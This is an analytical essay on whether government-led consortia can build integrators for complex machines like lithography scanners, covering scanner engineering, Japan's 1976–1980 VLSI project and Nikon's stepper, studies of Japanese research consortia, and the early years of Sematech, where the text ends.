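# Whether state-directed consortia can integrate complex machines, from Japan's VLSI project to China's lithography programme

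## What system integration means, and why it is hard

Lithography prints circuit patterns on a silicon wafer with light. Every advanced chip depends on it, and very few companies can build the machines. A government that wants its own lithography machine, or something comparably intricate such as a rocket or an airliner, often sets up a state-directed consortium, a group of firms and institutes whose joint programme the government initiates and largely funds or staffs. The consortium divides the machine into parts and gives each part to whoever knows most about it. One institute might develop the light source, another the lens, and another the stage, the fast-moving table that carries the wafer. Even if every part meets its specification, the consortium still has to make them work together as one machine.

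System integration is the work of designing, combining and adjusting components so that the whole machine meets its specification reliably. The integrator is the organisation that does this work and is responsible for the finished machine's performance. Governments can clearly pay for better components, but it is much less clear whether central funding and assigned staff can also create an integrator. States have tried often enough to provide evidence: Japan in its VLSI chip project of the 1970s, the United States in the chipmakers' consortium Sematech, the Soviet Union in computing, Western Europe in rockets and airliners, and China today in lithography.

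Whether state-directed consortia can integrate complex machines affects how long one country can limit another's computing power. A compute chokepoint is a product with so few suppliers that withholding it limits a country's supply of advanced chips. The clearest example is the EUV lithography machine, which prints the most advanced chips using extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of commercial EUV machines, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026). Immersion DUV, the older technique, uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and puts water between the lens and the wafer. An immersion machine costs about €50 million and a state-of-the-art EUV machine over €300 million, according to Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova's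 *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026). A government that loses access to these machines can start funding substitutes for their parts at once, but the chokepoint lasts until somebody makes the parts work together all day in a factory.

### How a scanner works

A lithography machine is a projector that shrinks its image. Light passes through a mask, or reticle, that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip at four times its final size. The optics reduce the image and focus it on a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy, repeating this until the wafer is covered. According to ASML, a finished chip needs 100 or more rounds of this process, each adding a new pattern on top of the earlier ones.

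A stepper exposes a whole field at once, the field being the rectangle that receives a single copy of the mask's pattern. A scanner exposes the field gradually, through a narrow slit of light, while the mask and wafer move past it in opposite directions. In *The Waferstepper Challenge*, an account of ASML's machines of around 2000, the systems engineer Gerrit Muller (2023) explains that scanning makes better use of the lens. It also requires the machine to print while the mask and wafer are moving.

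In an EUV scanner, the source shoots droplets of molten tin through a chamber, and a weak laser pulse flattens each one. A much stronger pulse then turns the droplet into plasma, which gives off EUV light. ASML's machines do this 50,000 times a second. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it to the illuminator, which shapes the beam before it reaches the mask. Almost all materials absorb EUV, including air and glass, so the light travels through a near-vacuum and the optics, including the mask, are mirrors. Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, counts four mirrors in the illuminator and six in the projection optics. An immersion scanner has its parts in the same order, but its light source is a 193-nanometre laser and it uses glass lenses in place of most of the mirrors.

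According to ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics*, the stages accelerate the wafer at 5 g and the mask at 15 g in the opposite direction, and the machine has to keep the two in step to the nanometre. Sensors read the wafer's position about 20,000 times a second, with an accuracy of 60 picometres, less than the size of a silicon atom. While the machine exposes a wafer on one table, it measures another on a second table, finding the position of the layers already printed and mapping the height of the surface so that the exposure will be in focus. It has to measure every wafer afresh because processing between exposures changes the wafers, according to Raaijmakers's article on one of ASML's immersion scanners. Control software uses all these measurements to correct the stages and the optics.

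Chipmakers judge the result by its overlay, throughput and uptime. Overlay is how accurately one printed layer lines up with the layer beneath it, which the wafer may have received weeks earlier on another machine. Throughput is the number of wafers processed per hour, and uptime is the share of time the machine is fit to run. *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* (van Gerven) gives ASML's NXE:3800E, an EUV scanner, an overlay of 0.9 nanometres between machines and a throughput of more than 220 wafers an hour. Its predecessor managed 1.1 nanometres and 160 wafers. These figures are for the machine alone. Slides from ASML (2023) list both the predecessor's 1.1 nanometres and an overlay of 1.7 nanometres on the customer's actual product, because the rest of the factory adds errors.

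### Why good parts do not add up

Three short calculations show where the difficulty lies. They are illustrations with round numbers, and none of them describes a particular machine.

Take overlay first. Engineers control it with an error budget, which divides the machine's total permitted error among its components. Suppose six components each displace the pattern by 1 nanometre. If the six errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is the root of the sum of their squares:

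√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √6 ≈ 2.4 nanometres

If six components each have an error of 1 nanometre, and the same rise in temperature pushes all six in one direction, the total error is 6 nanometres. With independent errors, the same components would typically produce a smaller total. Six institutes could therefore each correctly certify a part at 1 nanometre, and the machine could still miss its target by a wide margin, because the correlation between errors is not a property of any one part.

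Muller gives a real budget from 1999, slightly altered for commercial confidentiality. It allows 80 nanometres in total: 60 for differences between matched machines, 15 for the mask and 5 for a sensor effect. The 60 consists of 30 for a single machine, 25 for differences between lenses and 5 for matching accuracy. These errors are added directly, as systematic errors are. If the designers could have treated all five component errors as random and independent, the total would have been about 42 nanometres. A diagram from the same year, which Muller reproduces with the caption "Everything influences overlay", traces the error to sources such as vibration from cooling water, heat from the motors, sound, and the expansion of the wafer under the light that exposes it. The 1999 budget could leave most of these out as too small to matter. The smallest entries it did list were 1 nanometre, which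 is more than the entire machine overlay of an NXE:3800E. So as the specification tightens, engineers have to understand more interactions, even if the list of parts stays the same.

A machine's uptime can be much lower than that of its subsystems. Suppose a machine has twenty subsystems, each of which works 99% of the time, and the failure of any one stops the whole machine. If failures are independent, the machine works 0.99²⁰ of the time, or about 82%. To reach 95%, each subsystem would have to work about 99.7% of the time, with roughly a quarter of its original downtime. Correlation helps here, because if all twenty subsystems are down in the same hours, such as for planned maintenance, the machine loses only those hours. But arranging that takes someone with authority over all twenty schedules.

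The sum also leaves out faults that appear only when two subsystems have to work together. Muller says that a new generation of ASML machines has quite low uptime when first shipped, but that uptime improves quickly as the company learns from machines in use. That learning depends on a committed buyer who will take early, imperfect machines and help improve them.

An EUV mirror reflects about 70% of the light that reaches it, and the light must survive eleven reflections, from ten mirrors and the mask. At 70% per reflection, 0.70¹¹ or about 2% of the light reaches the wafer. At 65%, about 0.9% does. (Shintake's figure at 65% is 1.3%, because it leaves out the mask.) A shortfall of five percentage points at each reflection therefore requires a source about 2.3 times as powerful. ASML's current sources give about 600 watts, according to Evertiq, so the replacement would have to deliver about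 1,360. The most that ASML has shown is 1,000 watts, in a February 2026 proof of concept (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*).

More power also has side effects. Shintake notes that infrared light from the source's laser travels through the optics and heats the wafer, which disturbs overlay. Inadequate mirror coatings can therefore cause an alignment error that counts against another group's error budget. Improving one part can also require changes to others. For ASML's newest EUV machines, the German optics company Zeiss reduced the illuminator from four mirrors to three, which let more light through. The light then had to enter at a different angle, so the source had to be turned by about 28 degrees, as Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* recounts.

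Some of this coupling is useful. Gerard van Engelen, an engineer who led ASML's work on the wafer stage, told Control Design for *Taking Control to the Extreme* (2011) that the machine passes errors in the wafer stage forward to the mask stage, which corrects them. The wafer stage therefore does not have to be perfect if the mask stage can follow its errors, but a team that builds either stage alone cannot know how good that stage needs to be. Van Engelen also described problems that surfaced only during integration, such as disturbances from the wires and hoses connected to the stage. Early in a project, the engineers fixed such problems by changing the hardware, but later they had to fix them in the control software.

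A programme whose mirrors reflect 65% of the light can wait for better coatings, build a stronger source and deal with the heat, or accept a slower machine. Each component maker will probably prefer that the others do the extra work. Choosing among these options therefore requires design authority, the right to set the machine's architecture and overrule component makers.

### How leading firms kept losing their lead

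The best evidence that this kind of knowledge is distinct, and easy to lack, comes from the early history of lithography. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) distinguish two kinds of knowledge that a maker of complex products needs. Component knowledge concerns each part and the principle on which it works, while architectural knowledge concerns how the parts affect one another. In their example, a firm that makes large ceiling fans knows about motors, blades and controls, which a small portable fan also uses. But in a portable fan the motor sits in the room beside the blade, and size, noise, weight and airflow constrain each other in new ways.

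Henderson and Clark distinguish four kinds of innovation. Incremental innovation improves the parts without changing the relationships between them. Modular innovation replaces the principle behind a part, as when a digital telephone dial replaces an analogue one. Radical innovation changes both the principles and the relationships, as central air conditioning does for a fan maker. Architectural innovation keeps the principles but changes the relationships. Henderson and Clark argue that established firms find this kind especially hard to see, because nearly all their existing knowledge still looks relevant.

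They tested the idea on photolithographic alignment equipment, the predecessor of today's scanners. In a two-year field study, they collected development costs and sales for every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986. They also interviewed more than a hundred people, including each project's senior design engineer where possible, then sent their draft histories back to the participants for correction.

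The industry had passed through five generations of machine. A contact aligner pressed the mask against the wafer. A proximity aligner held the mask slightly away from the wafer to avoid damaging either. The scanning projection aligner used mirrors to cast the mask's image on the wafer at full size (despite the name, it was not a scanner in the modern sense). Next came the stepper, which the American firm GCA first sold in 1978, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Appearance of projection aligners for lithography* (2019). A second generation of steppers had larger lenses and aligned separately at each site on the wafer. The leading firm changed with each generation, even though the basic principles of source, lens, alignment and mechanics stayed almost the same.

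| Generation | Leading firm's share of sales | Share of a leader from the generation before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact aligner | Cobilt 44% | |
| Proximity aligner | Canon 67% | Kasper 8% |
| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer 78% | Canon 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA 55% | Perkin-Elmer 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon 70% | GCA 12% |

The shares are of cumulative sales up to 1986, when the second-generation stepper was still new, so the last row is the least settled. In nearly every case the established firm invested heavily in the next generation but gained little from it, so lack of effort does not explain the pattern.

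Henderson and Clark's most detailed case is Kasper Instruments, which by 1973 supplied about half the market for contact aligners. That year it brought out the first contact aligner that could also work in proximity mode. Both modes used a gap-setting mechanism. In contact mode, the mechanism only had to separate the mask and wafer while the operator aligned them. Its precision hardly mattered, because the two touched during exposure. In proximity mode, it had to hold the mask at exactly the right height above the wafer, and parallel to it, throughout the exposure. How well it did this depended as much on its connections to the rest of the machine as on its own design. Kasper modified the mechanism slightly and put the machine on sale.

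Customers complained about the accuracy of Kasper's aligners. Kasper's engineers attributed most of the trouble to the customers' wafer processing, which had usually been the cause with contact machines. When Canon's proximity aligner appeared, a Kasper team examined it by the criteria they used for their own products and pronounced it "merely a copy". The team did not recognise the importance of the redesigned gap mechanism, which made Canon's machine better, and Kasper left the industry in 1981.

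Perkin-Elmer's engineers made a subtler mistake about the stepper. They accurately forecast the progress of individual components but missed what better resists and lenses would do in combination. The analyst Dan Hutcheson compares the machines in ChipHistory's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history*. An early stepper cost about $600,000 and printed 11 wafers an hour, against $240,000 and 40 wafers an hour for a projection aligner, so the stepper looked uncompetitive on price and speed. But wafers from a well-run stepper had about one defect per square inch, compared with about four from projection, and a good memory chip cost roughly a fifth as much to make. Hutcheson calls it "a classic error to see lithography as a tool and not a system". GCA, which gained from Perkin-Elmer's mistake, later lost its lead to Nikon.

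Henderson and Clark trace such failures to the way firms store architectural knowledge, meaning knowledge of how a design's parts relate. Once a design has settled, engineers no longer need to think about these relationships. The knowledge remains in their habits, such as whom they talk to, which information they ignore and which remedy they try first. The motor group and the blade group, for example, meet every week because somebody once found that motors and blades interact. When the way they interact changes, the groups keep meeting but discuss the wrong things.

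The study describes itself as an exploration of the concept, covers only one industry, and relies heavily on people's recollections. It also reports that Kasper had trouble with automatic alignment, volume manufacturing and rapid changes of management. The argument is still persuasive because the pattern repeats. Bad luck or bad management could explain any one firm's failure, but it is a poor explanation for the lead changing hands at every transition.

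Applying the result to a state-directed consortium takes some care, because it concerns established firms handicapped by what they already knew. A new programme has nothing to unlearn, which Henderson and Clark think gives newcomers an advantage. But the newcomers in their table were companies that each designed and built whole machines. A consortium that divides up the work at the start fixes in its contracts who will talk to whom before anyone has learned which interactions matter. It may have a finished foreign machine to study, which helps because the broad architecture is no longer in doubt, but this may not be enough, since Kasper also had Canon's machine to study.

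### What an integrator has to know

Research on aircraft engines suggests that a small coordinating office needs more than architectural knowledge and cannot leave everything else to the institutes. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied engine control systems and concluded that firms whose products combine many technologies need to know more than they need for what they make themselves. Technologies advance at uneven rates, so an engine maker has to notice when one part has outrun the others and rebalance the design. Interactions between parts are also hard to predict, and when one goes wrong the firm must work out which supplier's part to change. Brusoni and colleagues conclude that buying a component and buying the knowledge behind it are separate decisions, so a firm can safely buy the component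 while keeping the knowledge in-house.

ASML works this way. It relies on Zeiss for its optics and on many other suppliers, and its own business is to make the whole machine perform. *From Nuts to Nodes, along the game trail* (Sytsma, 2022), a talk by one of its directors of integration, calls the company a "system integrator" and describes its method. Every function of the machine has a named owner and written specifications for what it receives from other functions and what it passes to them. Engineering blocks must pass tests before they are integrated. Sytsma put the number of possible test cases at over two billion a quarter, too many to run, so the engineers test early and concentrate on the ways customers really use the machines. Even so, ASML's knowledge of its own product is not all in one place. According to Roos, in *ASMLs MBSE journey from local optimization to system-level insight*,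 its systems engineers are still trying to connect separate models of parts of the machine.

A ministry office that manages contracts and leaves the physics to the institutes is in a weak position by this standard. When the optics institute asks for a looser tolerance and says the stage can compensate, the office cannot tell whether this is true.

### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each consortium, whatever it was building. One is who pays, because the payer decides whether the programme survives its first bad results and can insist that favoured firms get a share of the work, whether or not that suits the machine. Another is who holds design authority. Many programmes give a body that duty on paper, so better evidence of authority is an occasion when the body overruled a powerful member.

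If architectural knowledge lies largely in working habits, it also matters a great deal whether engineers share a building and an employer for ten years or come on loan from rival firms and leave after four. Staff on loan may learn a lot, but they take that knowledge back to their own firms. A programme can therefore spread knowledge widely among its members without leaving behind an organisation able to integrate the whole machine.

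Part of the integration happens in the customer's factory. Hutcheson describes how the American memory maker Mostek tried to start a production line that relied entirely on steppers. Its engineers did not know that the optical path had to be kept spotless, and defects that repeated across the wafers stopped the line. Texas Instruments and Motorola added steppers to existing lines slowly and learned what the machines needed. The speed of feedback also matters. In a schematic example of Muller's, a project that gets feedback every month reaches its target in eight months, while one that gets it every three months takes 25. A government can order a factory to install a domestic machine, but the supplier also needs that factory to use it heavily and promptly report everything that goes wrong.

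## Japan's VLSI project, 1976 to 1980

From 1976 to 1980, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) sponsored joint research by five rival Japanese computer makers and a state laboratory on very large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology for packing many more components onto a chip. Neither Nikon nor Canon was a member, although their capture of most of the world market for steppers during the following decade makes the project look like a state-directed consortium that produced an integrator. Nikon built its first stepper as a contractor, on an order that did not fit the official research plan.

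### How the project began

*From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) traces the idea for the project to leaders of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party in 1975. IBM was rumoured to be bringing out a computer built on VLSI chips by 1980 at the latest, and the party leaders thought Japan's computer industry was too fragmented to cope. They wanted the companies to share a laboratory.

The computer makers all objected because they preferred subsidies they could spend as they liked. MITI also had doubts, because in 1971 it had pushed the country's six computer makers into three pairs, and even the paired companies had barely cooperated. The firms gave in because joining was the only way to get the money. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba became members. The sixth company, Oki Electric, was in financial trouble and lost its place. MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory lent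 a few researchers, including Yasuo Tarui, who ran the joint laboratory.

Sakakibara puts the project's total cost at about 70 billion yen ($288 million) over four years, including 30 billion from the government. Sigurdson (2004), in *VLSI Revisited*, says that MITI provided 30 billion and the firms matched it, for a total of 60 billion. The accounts differ only on whether the firms spent 40 billion or 30 billion, and neither explains the gap. One possible reason is that much of the work took place inside the companies, where project spending is hard to separate from ordinary research. Sakakibara also describes the government's money as repayable, interest-free loans. If the firms repaid them in full, the subsidy was the interest they saved.

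The sum was large for Japan but not for the industry. Sakakibara puts it at two or three times what the five companies could otherwise have spent on semiconductor research. It came to about $72 million a year, less than the $96 million Texas Instruments alone spent on research in 1977, according to Pieczulewski's *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers* (1995).

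### A hundred researchers on loan

The companies argued for half a year about where to put the joint laboratory. Sigurdson recounts that they settled on a wing of NEC's research centre in Kawasaki, with a separate entrance and dining room so that NEC would gain no advantage from being next door. About 100 researchers worked there, nearly all of them on loan from the five companies, and most stayed for the full four years.

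Tarui's rule was that the laboratory should work only on "fundamental and common problems". In the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, he calls this one of the main reasons for the project's success. The laboratory studied finer patterns and better silicon crystals, which every member needed, and left out design techniques close to products, where the members competed. Choosing the topics still took about a year, and the managing director, a retired MITI official named Masato Nebashi, said the discussions looked like a quarrel.

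Applied work went to two other laboratories, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and one for NEC and Toshiba. The members cooperated less there. Okuyama (2012), in *半導体の歴史* ("The History of Semiconductors"), says the three companies in the first group each worked almost alone in practice. NEC and Toshiba formed a single team, but Toshiba had already decided to leave the mainframe business, so it had less to protect.

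In the joint laboratory, Tarui and Nebashi worked hard to get researchers from rival companies to talk to each other. Tarui chose the researchers himself, largely on their academic records, and asked the companies to lend them. He divided them into six teams, three of which worked on methods of printing fine patterns, and mixed people from different companies in each. The managers also chose some problems because they mattered to every team. Warped wafers, for example, caused trouble for people who designed printing machines, grew crystals or heated wafers. Nebashi took the researchers drinking as often as he could and listened to their complaints, which one participant called "management by whisky".

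The laboratory did produce joint work. The project filed more than 1,000 patent applications, of which about half came from the joint laboratory and 16% named inventors from different companies. But the researchers' employers continued to assess them, and when the project ended in March 1980, all the researchers returned to their companies, which divided up the equipment. So the laboratory left behind patents and better-trained people, but no organisation that could have built a machine.

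Tarui's rule had made such an organisation unnecessary. According to Nebashi, Tarui had full authority over the research, but this was not design authority over a product. Five competitors can agree on how oxygen affects a silicon crystal without anyone having to overrule Hitachi on a machine's layout.

### An order for a stepper

The research plan excluded photolithography for the finest patterns because the planners expected light to reach its limits soon. They favoured X-rays and the electron beam, which draws a pattern directly by scanning across the surface. Okuyama, drawing on books by Tarui and by Nikon's Shoichiro Yoshida, describes how the project still came to include the stepper, a photolithography machine.

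Yoshiyuki Takeishi, who led the third team, doubted that electron beams would ever be fast enough for mass production, because a beam has to draw every line in turn while light prints the mask's whole pattern at once. He expected factories to use electron beams to make masks, which they need in small numbers, and light to print wafers. So in 1976 he proposed ordering two experimental optical machines. One, from Nikon (then called Nippon Kogaku), would shrink the mask's pattern tenfold, and the other, from Canon, would print it at full size. His colleagues objected that optical lithography was outside the laboratory's purpose. Takeishi's group won approval for the orders by describing the machines as equipment for checking masks made with electron beams.

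Nikon already had most of what it needed. It had made lenses for producing photomasks since the early 1960s, and by 1964 one of them could resolve 1,260 lines per millimetre over a tiny field. It had also spent ten years working on ruling engines, machines that make optical gratings by cutting hundreds or thousands of parallel grooves per millimetre into glass. The first was too inaccurate for most practical uses. For the second, finished in 1971, Nikon bought the basic mechanical parts from an American toolmaker and developed the control system itself. The system measured the position of the glass with a laser and adjusted the glass's speed to match the diamond cutter. Nikon later adapted this system to move the wafer in its steppers.

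Yoshida had worked on both ruling engines, and then on a machine for measuring photomasks to a fraction of a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre). In Addison's *Oral History of Shoichiro Yoshida* (2012), he says that this technology carried over easily to steppers because the two machines were so similar. His group was thinking about a stepper by about 1972. According to Okuyama, Yoshida and the lens designer Zenji Wakimoto described the idea to the president of the American company GCA/David Mann, who replied that such a precise machine would be too slow for mass production. GCA later reconsidered and brought a stepper to market first.

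Once the order came, Yoshida led the design of the whole machine, drawing on Nikon's own specialists in lenses and precision mechanics. One problem was that a mercury lamp bright enough to expose the wafer also gave off heat, which could disturb the optics and the stage. Nikon put the lamp away from the main body and brought in the light through optical fibres, rearranging the fibres along the way to even out the beam.

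Nikon delivered the prototype in July 1978, the year GCA put its stepper on sale. The laboratory tested the machine heavily and passed the data to equipment makers and chipmakers. Encouraged by the results, Nikon's engineers persuaded their management to turn the prototype into a product. The commercial version, the NSR-1010G, could print details as small as 1 micrometre, and Nikon delivered the first to the watchmaker Citizen in January 1980. In 1981 Nikon sold its first two mass-production machines to NEC and Toshiba.

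The early steppers were too slow for much factory work. Nikon's next model, also from 1981, shrank the pattern fivefold instead of tenfold and exposed a field of 15 by 15 millimetres instead of 10 by 10. Each exposure covered 2.25 times the area, so the machine needed far fewer exposures per wafer. The museum's *g-line stepper* page reports nearly three times the throughput. GCA brought out a fivefold machine in 1983, and Canon followed in 1984.

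By the late 1980s Nikon had about 60% of the world stepper market and Canon about 30%, according to Takahashi, a former Canon engineer, in *Investigation on Systemization of Technological Development of Photolithography Equipment*. Takahashi gives GCA about 90% at the start of the decade. In Pieczulewski's figures, which are lower because they cover all lithography equipment, Nikon rose from 13.5% in 1982 to 37.9% in 1989, and Canon from 15.8% to 24.1%. Nikon was already ahead of GCA in 1982 by these figures, which is hard to reconcile with GCA still having 90% of the stepper market then, so GCA's dominance may have been briefer than Takahashi suggests.

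### Contractors outside the consortium

The project paid Nikon and Canon for equipment and services, but they took no part in its discussions and had no access to the shared research. Sigurdson says the members excluded them deliberately, to keep outsiders from making "unjustified gains". This seems slightly inconsistent with Okuyama's account of test data going back to the equipment makers. Probably both are right, and Nikon learned how its own machine performed without seeing what the members had discovered about making chips.

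The contracts seem to have mattered more for their information than for their money. According to Pieczulewski, Canon had to put 30 engineers on its prototype, and the payment covered only a fifth to a quarter of the development cost. But Canon also got a precise specification that reflected the needs of five very large potential customers. Pieczulewski thinks that without it the company would have found it difficult to agree on a direction, let alone justify the risk.

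The joint laboratory used a similar method with silicon. It asked five wafer makers for samples 125 millimetres across, measured their warping, counted their tiny defects, reported the results and asked for new samples. In Okuyama's account, this greatly improved the quality of Japanese wafers. In both cases the consortium acted as an expert customer. It described what chipmakers would need in a few years, paid for early attempts and identified their faults, but left the design to a company whose business depended on selling the result.

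Unlike the joint laboratory, Nikon had design authority over the whole stepper and kept its engineers. Yoshida joined the company in 1956, worked on precision machines for twenty years before the stepper, took charge of the stepper division in 1983 and eventually became chairman. Whatever he and his colleagues learned about how a lens, a lamp and a stage disturb one another stayed at Nikon for the next machine.

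The chipmakers then became committed buyers. NEC and Toshiba bought the first production steppers. As members of the consortium, they had paid for the prototype and could see its test results. The museum's *Advancing miniaturization requires the use of steppers in lithography* (2019) links Nikon and Canon's later success to the Japanese memory makers' dominance of their own market. Nikon had sold 1,000 lithography machines by 1987, according to its *History*.

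The VLSI project probably brought Nikon into the stepper business several years early, just as chipmakers were about to start buying steppers in quantity. A company could build a stepper without the project, since GCA had one on sale before Nikon did. Nikon had the lenses, the controls and the idea by the early 1970s, but it lacked a customer. Yoshida, who led the work, thought the order was decisive and called Nikon's success in the world market "a gift from this" in the museum's *Impressive Achievements in Microfabrication Equipment*. He may have been generous to the work's sponsor, but the order came two years before GCA's machine went on sale, when Nikon would have had little commercial reason to take the risk.

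### The case against the project

The project relied mainly on electron-beam lithography, but chipmakers never had to adopt it for mass production because optical lithography kept improving through the 1980s. The laboratory built three kinds of electron-beam machine, and Tarui claimed in 1980 that Japan had overtaken IBM in that field. The machines proved useful for making masks, as Takeishi had expected, but this was a much smaller role than the planners had intended. The feared new IBM computer never appeared either.

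This makes it harder to use the VLSI project as an argument for central planning. The part that did most for Japanese lithography entered the programme under a false description, and a stricter director, or a ministry that checked purchases against the plan, could easily have stopped it. The project deserves some credit for giving a team leader enough freedom to back a second approach. But a government that copied only the official plan would have copied the electron-beam work and missed that second approach.

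The planners also seem to have given little thought, at first, to building up Japanese equipment makers. Sakakibara cites an estimate that a quarter to a third of the money went on advanced American equipment. With a total budget of $288 million, that is $72 million to $96 million. Buying the best machines available was a reasonable way to do research, and it gave the members a standard for judging domestic machines. But the purchases suggest that the rise of Nikon and Canon was partly a side effect.

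The share of imported machines in Japan's chip-equipment market fell from 70 or 80% in the project's first years to about 50% in 1980. Nikon delivered its first commercial stepper only in January 1980, so steppers contributed almost nothing to the fall, which must have come from other kinds of equipment. Supporters can cite the fall as a success, though Sakakibara does not separate the project's effect from the general growth of Japanese suppliers.

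Some company insiders told Sigurdson that the project benefited only the equipment makers. They complained that the researchers had little support from their companies' business divisions, and that the programme, which was aimed at mainframe computers, concentrated on memory chips and neglected microprocessors and other logic chips. Kim (2013), *Interfirm Cooperation in Japan's Integrated Circuit Industry, 1960s–1970s*, offers a rival explanation for the strength of Japan's chipmakers. It draws on interviews with engineers and managers from NEC, Toshiba and Fujitsu, and gives much of the credit to the chips that the chipmakers developed jointly with makers of calculators and telephone equipment.

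Sigurdson himself thinks the project helped the chipmakers a great deal, and the insiders' view may be too harsh. But if the insiders are right, the project is more interesting as evidence about integration, because the lasting benefit would have gone to outside companies that had to deliver complete machines, while the members gained little despite having all the shared research.

### What later consortia show

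One project cannot show whether such consortia generally work. The economists Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara (not the Sakakibara who wrote the 1983 study) tested this on a large number of them in *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997). They found that companies that joined government-sponsored consortia often spent more on research and also got more out of it, partly because they learned from one another.

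Their later study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), examined which kinds did best. It has usable data on about 145 consortia that began between 1980 and 1992, so it excludes the VLSI project. For each consortium, officials at the Japanese Patent Office identified the patent classes closest to its goals. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted the members' patents in those classes before, during and after the project, and compared them with the patents of similar companies that had not joined. The comparison matters because governments tend to pick promising fields and strong companies, which would probably have patented more anyway.

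Members improved relative to the other companies. The gain looks large in the simpler comparisons but shrinks to about 5% in the one that best controls for lasting differences between companies and projects. In many of the consortia, patents from the joint research belonged to the consortium rather than to the company that made the discovery. Members' patenting tended to level off as projects neared their end and then rise sharply. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies held back useful discoveries until they could own them.

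Economic theory predicts that a consortium will do better if its members can learn a lot from one another, and worse if they sell competing products, because competition then eats up the profit from any joint discovery. To measure the first of these, Branstetter and Sakakibara listed how many patents each company held in each technical field. If F is that list for a company, the closeness of companies i and j is

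T = (Fᵢ · Fⱼ) / √((Fᵢ · Fᵢ)(Fⱼ · Fⱼ))

The measure of technical closeness is 1 if two companies spread their patents across fields in the same proportions and 0 if they have no field in common. Consortia with technically closer members did better, and this result held up in the strictest test. Competition between members appeared to do harm, but less consistently. The VLSI project's members were technically close and also close competitors, so its prospects under this theory would have been mixed.

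The finding most relevant to Tarui's rule is that consortia doing more basic research did clearly better. It rests on 53 of the consortia, for which the companies' research managers had rated how basic or applied the work was. On the published coefficients, the ratio of patents after a consortium's start to patents before it was about a third higher for a consortium one standard deviation more basic than average. Centralising the research made no detectable difference. The size of the budget did not seem to matter much either, though Branstetter and Sakakibara warn that their spending data are poor enough to hide an effect.

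A government hoping to create an integrator should find this discouraging, because getting a machine to run all day in a factory is highly applied research. Rival companies have good reasons to share their understanding of silicon but withhold details of their products. However, the ratings are managers' opinions and cover only about a third of the consortia. The study also measures success in patents, and making a prototype reliable may produce very few of them. A low score for applied consortia therefore does not show that they failed to build working machines.

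## Sematech and the American stepper makers

A decade after the VLSI project, the United States tried something similar, partly because American chipmakers believed the Japanese project had worked. Between 1988 and 1992 the consortium Sematech (from "semiconductor manufacturing technology") spent $145 million on lithography, mostly on two American companies, GCA and Silicon Valley Group (SVG). Both produced machines that could compete technically with Nikon's and Canon's. But GCA's owner closed it in 1993, and ASML bought SVG in 2001.

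GCA and SVG already designed and built whole machines, so Sematech did not have to create an integrator. Its history bears on the narrower question of whether public money and shared engineering can keep an integrator in business when its customers are free to buy elsewhere.

### Why the chipmakers joined forces

At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore described the industry's alarm. American chipmakers got 80 to 90% of the wafers they started to the end of the production line, while Japanese companies managed 98%. Japanese plants also processed two to three times as many wafers in a given time with the same equipment, which suggests that much of the trouble lay in how American plants ran their machines.

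Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor urged his rivals to act together. In 1987 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the chip industry's decline a threat to national security and recommended a consortium. According to *The Tunnel at the End of the Light*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the Reagan administration at first opposed the idea as industrial policy. Congress approved it, however, and Reagan signed the bill. Fourteen companies joined, including IBM, Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments and AT&T. The Defense Department agreed to contribute about $100 million a year for five years through its research agency, DARPA, and the members matched that amount. Sematech accepted only American companies and turned away the Japanese chipmaker NEC, which had an American plant, according to *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003).

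Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, but no less than $1 million and no more than $15 million. The Defense Department paid half of Sematech's costs but had little say over projects, because Congress accepted the companies' argument that industry knew best. This mattered later, when the department wanted American stepper makers to survive and the members were deciding whose steppers to buy.

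Many of Sematech's staff were on loan, as in Tarui's laboratory in Kawasaki. *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), a review by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, counted 716 people at Sematech in 1991. Member companies had lent 219 of them, typically for two years, and these made up nearly 60% of the technical staff. The turnover did less harm than it would have in a consortium building its own machine, because GCA and SVG employed their own engineers and kept design authority over their steppers.

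### From a shared factory to the suppliers

Sematech first planned to develop advanced manufacturing processes in its own factory in Austin, Texas, and hand them to its members. Moore recalled that the planners wanted two production lines, one using IBM's technology and the other AT&T's, each for a different kind of memory chip. The plan went badly. Some members expected to receive next-generation chip technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. Sematech also discovered that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume. By then it had spent heavily on the site, where GAO put the cost of building the factory and its utilities and renovating the offices at $177 million.

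In 1989 Sematech shifted its focus to the companies that made its members' equipment. It now aimed to sustain or create at least one world-class American producer of every major type of chipmaking machine. *SEMATECH 1990* (Mayer, 1990), a report to Congress from the consortium's federal advisory council, puts research outside Sematech at 20% of spending in 1988, 30% in 1989 and a planned 53% in 1990, with about half of the 1990 sum going to lithography.

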